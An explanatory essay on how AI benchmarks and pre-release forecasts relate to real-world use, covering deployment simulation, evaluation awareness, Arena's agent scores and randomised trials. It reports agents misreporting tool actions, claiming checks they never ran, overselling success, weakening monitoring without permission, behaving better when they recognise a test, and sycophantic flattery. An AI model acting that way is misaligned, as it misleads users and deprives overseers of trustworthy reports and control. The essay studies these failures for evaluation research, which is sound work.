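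Adversarial prompts, which people or models write to get past a model's safety training, are the standard example of a deliberately unusual test. Few users send them, but those who do can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore uses automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

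Models can also gain new abilities before anyone asks for them. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Few people would have asked an older model to do this, so logs from older models can't show how a new one would respond.

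### Failure rates on selected prompts

OpenAI's system cards report how often a model fails on "challenging prompts". The prompts come from real users, but OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models weren't handling well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4, so we can compare them. The table converts both to failures per 100,000 replies.

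| Type of disallowed content | Challenging prompts | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16,900 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 3.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0 | 11.4 |

Sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence in real use, but graphic violence was more common on the challenging prompts. No single conversion factor would correct the rates from the challenging prompts, which were about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and over 1,200 times the real rate for violence. For non-violent crime, the model passed every challenging prompt but still failed in real conversations.

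The rate in use depends on two things that a selected test doesn't measure:

rate in use = s × (failure rate on selected requests) + (1 − s) × (failure rate on all others)

Here s is the share of real requests that resemble the selected ones. If s is one in 10,000 and the model fails on 10% of those requests, they add one failure per 100,000 requests overall. Ordinary requests could easily add another 20 failures per 100,000, a rate too low for a small test to detect.

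Selection can also exaggerate how much new models have improved. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a random 1% of requests, and a benchmark's makers keep only the requests that the old model failed. The old model then scores 0% and the new one 99%, although they are equally good. Real failures are less random, so the bias will usually be smaller. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this bias in one of its tests, where two older models did worse on adversarial prompts that attackers had designed to defeat earlier models.

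The same mistake is possible with preferences. A 65% win rate on expert prompts doesn't mean that 65% of users will prefer the model.

### Simulating a deployment

To estimate a rate in use before release, a developer needs ordinary requests and the new model's answers to them. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, gets both by replaying old conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

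1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader model count each known kind of failure. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

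For hateful content from GPT-5.4, the forecast was 25 failures per 100,000 replies. The rate after release was 39.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that its method could forecast any property of a model in use, not just failures. For example, a preference benchmark could show people the old and new replies to the same conversation, though the people judging them would not be the original users.

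The method replaces only one reply, so it doesn't show how users would react to the new model. The team found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts, but it describes those experiments as preliminary.

The forecasts also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with Thinking versions of GPT-5 models and from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and conversations with attached files. Failures that involve confidential documents or long agent sessions could be much more common than forecast.

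### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test was the release of GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of failure on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It also applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases.

For a release decision, it helps to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, there were 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the team could also make a forecast from challenging prompts. Forecasts from the simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and forecasts from the challenging prompts did in 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation forecasts were right in all four cases and the challenging-prompt forecasts in two.

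Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts never produced a failure from any model and so gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

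Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than the simplest forecast, that every failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The results didn't support this. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score on the measure chosen in advance was no better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as support).

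Among the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast on 8. That is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Selecting only the rates that changed this much also makes the no-change forecast look poor.

The published correlation also needs careful reading. Across 60 combinations of failure and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of this arises because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and real rates. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast would have given about 0.87.

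Two failures involving tools show the method at its best and worst. Misreporting what a tool had done rose from 65 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, close to the forecast of 198. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had looked something up. This rose from 11 to 35 per 100,000, but the forecast was 1.7, which was 21 times too low. A developer who trusted that forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

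Most of that error seems to come from the simulator rather than from a change in what users asked. To separate the two causes, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users inside the simulator, then compared the failure rates with those in actual use. If the simulator had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulator generated replies through a different technical system from ChatGPT's. They have since corrected this.

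The simulation did better against numerical estimates based on challenging prompts, beating them on six of nine kinds of failure (p = 0.047). The team doesn't count this as confirmation because it corrected errors in its analysis after seeing the outcomes.

The search for unlisted failures has succeeded in only one test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their search would have caught it before release. They already knew about the behaviour when they ran this test, and they call the evidence limited.

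All of these comparisons use the same grader before and after release. If the grader misses half of all failures, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, so they will still agree.

### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public log of volunteers' conversations, could serve as a substitute. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies for about 100,000 of its conversations. A grader counted failures of 19 kinds, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates with those in ChatGPT.

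The estimates were roughly right. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, in a set where the most common failures were some 10,000 times as common as the rarest. In the main study, which covered three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Estimates from WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to show that a new model is 30% safer than the last.

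Outside researchers also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, and seeing it helps a grader spot deception. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Predictions from WildChat were far less accurate for failures connected with agent work, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to carry on in the background. For the six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, so the models had little opportunity to fail in these ways.

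Replaying agent sessions is difficult even with private logs, because the developer also has to simulate the tools. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. A second model simulated the tools' responses and could consult the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services.

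The researchers then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it had it. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions this way, its failure rates were also close to the real ones. OpenAI has since run a simulation for GPT-6 Astra using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

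The alternative is to count failures in real agent sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 transcripts, including public ones from SWE-chat. Agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, also counts failures such as unauthorised actions in real agent sessions. These rates describe actual use, at least for the people whose sessions were available, but they come too late to inform a release decision.

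### When invented scenarios give the same ranking

One result from Sheahan and Carroll suggests that realistic requests may matter less than the rest of their study implies. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight. The two rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

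This is surprising because the two sets of requests have so little in common. About 3% of the WildChat sample consisted only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the match. The first is that behaviour in ordinary conversations reflects a general tendency that also affects what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, WildChat can provide some evidence about dangerous failures that never occur in it. The second is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case, the match is weak evidence about rare and serious failures. The researchers say they don't know which explanation is correct.

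*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that, among 24 models, those that scored high on one category of alignment test tended to score high on others. This makes a general tendency more plausible, but ordinary faults could also produce the pattern by lowering a model's score in every category. A more direct test would be to score Petri's most serious failures separately and check whether the WildChat ranking still predicts them.

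Release dates may also explain part of the match. Sheahan and Carroll saw similar trends over time on both measures. If newer models generally behave better, almost any two tests will rank them above older ones. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would reduce this problem. Two smaller doubts are that the researchers had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching to a different OpenAI judge hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could share a bias.

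The match doesn't contradict the poor results from challenging prompts. Those prompts were used to predict changes in a single kind of failure between successive models from one company, which is much harder than ranking 11 models on their overall behaviour. Even if Petri ranks models perfectly, its scores don't show how many users will experience a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's behavior in invented scenarios can also differ from its behavior in real use because it recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might behave better when it suspects a test.

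Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being evaluated. They gave each conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from real use or from an evaluation. They also checked how often the original model's reasoning discussed how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
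| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME, a maths competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.1% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating to get a high score | 100% | 76.0% |

The copy seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Tidy requests may therefore make a test easier to recognise as well as easier to pass. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The copy identified nearly all of the AIME conversations, yet the original model rarely reasoned about oversight while solving the problems. Recognising a test is also less likely to distort a maths score, since a model can't get the right answer just by behaving well. The problem is greater in the last two rows, where the test measures good behaviour.

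Transformer, a news site, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra much more often mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate may be even higher. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this limited what Apollo's own tests could show. When such a model misbehaves less in invented scenarios, it may have become safer or only better at recognizing that they are invented.

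Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues, but one may remain. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment, whereas an unreleased model has to continue an older model's and might detect earlier replies that it would not have written.

### Choosing a test and its size

An evaluator needs a random sample of users' requests to estimate how often a failure will happen or which model most of those users will prefer. Designed scenarios are better for finding out whether a model can do a very hard task, or whether it can fail dangerously at all, and they should make the answer as clear as possible. A benchmark that includes both kinds of test should report a separate score for each, because their average would describe neither ordinary use nor the extremes.

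Random samples have to be very large when failures are rare. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that N random conversations contain no example is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The chance of seeing no failures in N conversations falls to 5% when N is about 3/p, where p is the chance of failure in each conversation. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations therefore takes about 300,000 conversations to find with 95% confidence. Measuring its rate takes many more. The table compares this with a designed scenario in which the model fails once in 20 attempts.

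| Aim | Real rate of 1 in 100,000 | Real rate of 1 in 10 million | Scenario with a rate of 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least one failure (95% chance) | 300,000 | 30 million | 60 |
| Measure the rate to within about 20% | 10 million | 1 billion | 1,800 |
| Detect that a new model fails 1.5 times as often (80% chance) | 8 million per model | 800 million per model | 1,500 per model |

Designed scenarios require far fewer resources, but 60 attempts at one scenario provide little evidence about any other. A safety test therefore needs many different scenarios and repeated attempts at each.

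The last row of the table also helps explain why the simulation did poorly on small changes. Detecting a 1.5-fold rise in a failure that starts at 10 per 100,000 would take about 800,000 conversations per model. The team had about 200,000 for most of the releases in the study.

OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. It set a stricter standard for new kinds of failure, assuming that its search would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times and allowing for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, it could rule out only new failures that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies.

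Williams and colleagues suggest finding rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations where a failure seems likely, then correcting for the selection. Suppose a filter that takes little compute picks out 1% of conversations, and these contain 90% of the failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations overall would occur about once in 110,000 of the selected ones. About 330,000 replays would then give a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 30 million without the filter. To estimate how often the failure occurs in use, the developer would still need to know how many failures the filter misses, which means replaying a large number of ordinary conversations too.

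## Checking scores against usefulness in practice

Realistic requests, careful judges and sensible weights make a score more likely to reflect usefulness, but confirming that it does requires comparing the score with what happened when people used the models. Most benchmark papers instead compare their scores with another preference ranking, usually Arena's.

### Why agreement with Arena is weak evidence

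Suppose a new benchmark's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with Arena's ratings, and Arena's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with how much the models help people at work. (The 0.5 is invented.) The new benchmark's own correlation with helpfulness could then be anywhere in the range

0.9 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.45 ± 0.38

which runs from about 0.07 to 0.83. At the low end, the new benchmark would reproduce almost everything about Arena except the part that has to do with helping people.

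A correlation across many models is also weak evidence about the few that anyone is choosing between. Suppose the 0.9 comes from models whose Arena ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points. Among leading models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.2, because most of the 0.9 reflects the gap between strong new models and weak old ones.

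Stronger evidence has to come from outside the ratings. The cheapest evidence to collect is what users do after reading an answer, since the logs already contain it. Finished work is better evidence, because someone can check whether it is good enough to use. Randomised trials are better still. They can show whether a model made a difference, because they compare people who had it with similar people who didn't. They also cost the most, so they cover few models and tasks.

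### What people do after reading an answer

Votes on public question sites are one record of how people respond to answers. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu. They sorted each question's answers into four levels by vote count. They then asked language models to write an answer aimed at each level, and scored real and generated answers for logic, emotional appeal and memorable expression.

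In answers meant to get more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real sites, popular answers had more emotional appeal, livelier expression and slightly less explicit reasoning. A predictor trained on the generated answers ranked other generated answers almost perfectly (correlation 0.95), but its correlation with votes on real answers was −0.07.

Judge models also did badly. Given four real answers to a question, they picked the most popular one only 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Ties may explain some of the shortfall, because one judge, Claude, scored below 25% even though its rankings had a weak positive correlation with votes (0.18).

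This is good evidence that judge models can't predict votes on these sites, but votes are a poor measure of usefulness. Most voters didn't ask the question, and a funny answer can get thousands of votes without helping anyone. People may also choose differently when they see two answers side by side. When the researchers asked 100 annotators which of two answers they would like or endorse, the annotators chose the generated answer over a real one from the same level 60% of the time.

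A user's next message is better evidence, because it comes from the person who needed the answer. If someone asks for a cover letter and then writes "shorter, and mention my degree", we learn two things they wanted. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted 34,876 such expectations from 12,000 WildChat conversations. Six models then answered the opening requests from half of these conversations, and GPT-4o rated how well each answer met each expectation on a scale from 1 to 5. On a sample of 283 expectations, its ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of human annotators.

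GPT-4o also had the highest average score, at 2.72. The other five models, all small and open, averaged between 2.00 and 2.69. Answers scored relatively well on coherence but worse on practicality and on following the user's constraints. The models were also poor at guessing what users would want. When allowed to list ten expectations after reading the opening request, even the best model covered only about 40% of those in the follow-up messages.

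This method is better for finding what answers lack than for estimating how often users are satisfied, so the low scores don't mean that most answers disappoint people. The expectations are things the original answer lacked, so users who got everything they wanted in that answer contribute none. The original answers also came from OpenAI's models. A new model that answers similarly will tend to leave out the same things, while the test may not detect faults that those models didn't have. Some people also discover what they want only by reading a first draft.

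### How Agent Arena scores models

In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on users' behaviour. It covers Agent Mode, which people mostly use for whole jobs such as building a website. Each new session uses one model, which Arena picks at random and doesn't reveal, so users don't compare two answers.

Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of people and tasks, so differences in their results come from the models or from luck. In ordinary usage logs, people choose their model, so the mix can differ. If professional programmers choose Claude and bring it harder jobs, Claude's success rate will look too low.

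At launch, Arena scored five signals:

| Signal | What counted in a model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on the task was "approve" |
| Praise vs complaint | The user praised the work more often than they complained |
| Steerability | The model fixed a mistake when corrected, and the user accepted the fix |
| Bash recovery | The model needed few further attempts after a command failed |
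| Tool hallucination | The model didn't call a tool that doesn't exist |

Arena calls its method causal tracing. In its simplest form, the score for each signal is the model's average result minus the average across all K models:

effect of model m = (average result with m) − (1/K) × Σ (average result with each model)

Suppose three models complete 80%, 70% and 60% of their tasks. The average is 70%, so they score +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model completes 90%, the average rises to 75%, and the first three drop to +5, −5 and −15 although they complete the same share of tasks as before. Arena also adjusts for how often it assigned each model, gives recent sessions more weight, and averages the signals into one score. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 10.86% above the average model.

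Random assignment doesn't make Agent Mode's visitors representative of other users, and it guarantees a fair comparison between models only if every session counts. Users can leave without clicking anything, and if they do this more often after a failure, the remaining clicks will make weak models look better than they are. Arena says the system may also switch models during a session if a response is likely to fail. Unless the failure counts against the original model, that model's score will be too high.

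### What the new definitions changed

The original steerability score had a similar flaw. It counted only cases in which a user had corrected the model, and the number of those cases depends on how many mistakes the model makes.

Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 tasks right on the first attempt and fixes 5 of its 10 mistakes after a correction. Model B gets 50 right and fixes 40 of its 50 mistakes. A's users end up with 95 good results and B's with 90, but the original score would be 50% for A and 80% for B.

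Arena changed the definition on 30 September 2026. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge, so models get credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections count more heavily than a single correction that solves the problem.

On 12 October, Arena replaced its bash recovery score with a bash reliability score. The old score ignored sessions without errors, so a model that made no errors got no credit. It also counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even if the two were unrelated. The automatic rules for spotting failures flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed some real errors. A judge model now identifies which commands failed through the agent's own fault, and the new score measures failures per command.

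Many models' scores shifted as a result, although the models hadn't changed. Behavioural signals depend on how people define them, even if they seem more objective than votes, and a definition that sounds reasonable can reward the wrong models. Readers also need to know which definition a score uses. Arena's help page of 18 November still gave the old definitions of both signals in its FAQ.

Some signals used in scoring have little to do with what users want. By November, Arena had dropped tool hallucination from its main score, but bash reliability made up a quarter of that score. Someone who wants a working website may not care how many commands failed while the model was building it.

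The choice of signals can decide which model looks best. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered about 1.06 million sessions on 22 November. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and 158 ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. On task completion (formerly confirmed success), Sonnet came first with 1346, followed by Fable with 1338 and Opus with 1334. Most of Fable's overall lead must therefore come from the other signals. Fable's median task cost $33.11 and Sonnet's cost $8.38, so someone who mainly wants users to approve the finished job has little reason to pay for Fable.

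Task completion also has a weakness, because users can approve work they haven't checked. Arena examined 90,000 agent sessions for its Alignment Index and found agents claiming to have run checks they never performed. A user who believes such a claim may well approve the work.

### Finished work

People who have to maintain what an AI model produces are harder to mislead. SWE-bench Verified counts a coding task as solved if the new code passes automated tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, asked whether the software's maintainers would accept that code. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions.

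The maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a model that scores 60% on the benchmark would produce acceptable code for about 30% of the tasks. METR doesn't treat this as a limit on the models' ability, because a human programmer could have read the maintainers' comments and tried again. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

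Reviewing the code takes time too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose after adoption, but the gains didn't fully carry over into software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code needed revision. A benchmark that stops when the agent hands over its code doesn't measure this extra work. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, though, so other changes they made at the time may explain part of the result.

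The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. An agent gets the same brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

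High exam scores did not predict the 2.5% result, since leading models were already doing very well on tests such as MMLU. Arena's coding index only partly matches the newer results. Both put Fable 5.2 well ahead, but the index places Opus 5.5 about 100 points above GPT-6 Astra, while the two are level on the freelance projects. Some disagreement is unsurprising because much of the freelance work isn't coding.

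### Trials with software developers

Even finished work doesn't show how the same person would have done without the model. To find out, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

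METR found that AI tools slowed developers down, despite rising scores on coding benchmarks. A preference vote would have been no better at revealing the slowdown, because the developers would have said they worked faster with AI. The result applies to experts working on code they knew well, with the tools of early 2025.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, which began in August 2025. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

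METR considers even these figures unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI cuts the time by 60% on a quarter of a developer's work and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15% overall. But if the developer withholds that quarter, the trial will show no saving.

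METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report their time. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

Methods that need fewer resources have produced larger estimates. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. By these estimates, the staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI, which METR calls a soft upper bound. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

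METR's newest trial gives everyone the same task, so participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI best. In the pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

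These two models were only two points apart on Arena's text leaderboard in early September 2026, so the leaderboard didn't reflect such a gap. The result shows that models nearly tied in votes can perform very differently on a particular job. One pilot task can't show that Arena ranks chat answers wrongly, though, and few of Arena's visitors ask for anything like it.

### Trials of medical advice

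The clearest test of whether benchmarks predict usefulness comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in Britain in late 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant read about an illness as if they had it, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

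The researchers wrote ten scenarios with the help of doctors, who agreed on the right course of action for each. The models almost always named a relevant condition when given the full scenario directly, but participants who talked to the same models usually did not name one.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | About 69% |
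| Participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary information. But the larger drop came after the model mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

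The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for people with one. All the groups chose the right course of action about equally often, 43% of the time overall.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions from the MedQA dataset. The models' scores had little relation to how well participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time.

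Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real participants would do. Language models playing the patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing a course of action, real participants scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated.

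A preference benchmark would probably have missed the problem too. An annotator might reasonably have given a high rating to an answer that listed the right condition among two wrong ones, without knowing that the participant would pick a wrong one. But the trial's models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain.

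*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of family doctors there, to use medical records software with or without a language model that commented on their decisions.

Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations, and the odds that they approved of the diagnosis and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

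The experts did much the same job as a benchmark's annotators, and they saw an improvement that didn't show up in the patients' outcomes. This may be partly because clinicians often didn't act on the model's advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 serious warnings from the model as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of them in full.

A modest benefit is still possible, since the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest change in rarer events, such as deaths, could take more than 100,000 patients. Few developers could run a trial that large for every new model, so they will still need benchmarks for most decisions.

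### When people prefer answers that don't serve them

In these trials, people mostly misjudged the help they were getting. With flattery, the quality that people enjoy can itself do the damage.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the few users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

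Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how flattery affects people in two experiments with 1,604 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or was less agreeable. The flattering chatbot left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

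*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025) found something similar for political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, so a benchmark based on their votes would have ranked it first.

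Trial results alone don't justify a benchmark's makers in overruling the voters, because researchers choose what counts as usefulness in a trial. Cheng and colleagues treated willingness to repair a relationship as the better outcome, but some people are right to stand their ground. METR measured time, yet one of its developers hesitated to join the second trial, explaining, "I really like using AI!" Working a little more slowly may be sensible if it takes less effort. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers. Many who objected missed its warmth, and an outsider can't easily say that this was worth nothing.

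The case for overruling a vote is strongest when voters are failing to meet their own goals. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study were trying to name the right illness, and the developers in METR's study believed they were saving time. Most would presumably have reconsidered if they had seen the results. The case is also good when someone else is harmed, such as a friend who never gets an apology. It is much weaker when researchers object only because they disapprove of what people like.

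Researchers could test this by returning to the voters a few weeks later, telling them what is known about how each kind of answer turned out, and asking which kind they would want next time. If voters changed their minds, the benchmark's makers would have good reason to give the first votes less weight. If voters still chose the flattering answer, the makers should report that preference and publish the measured harm beside it.
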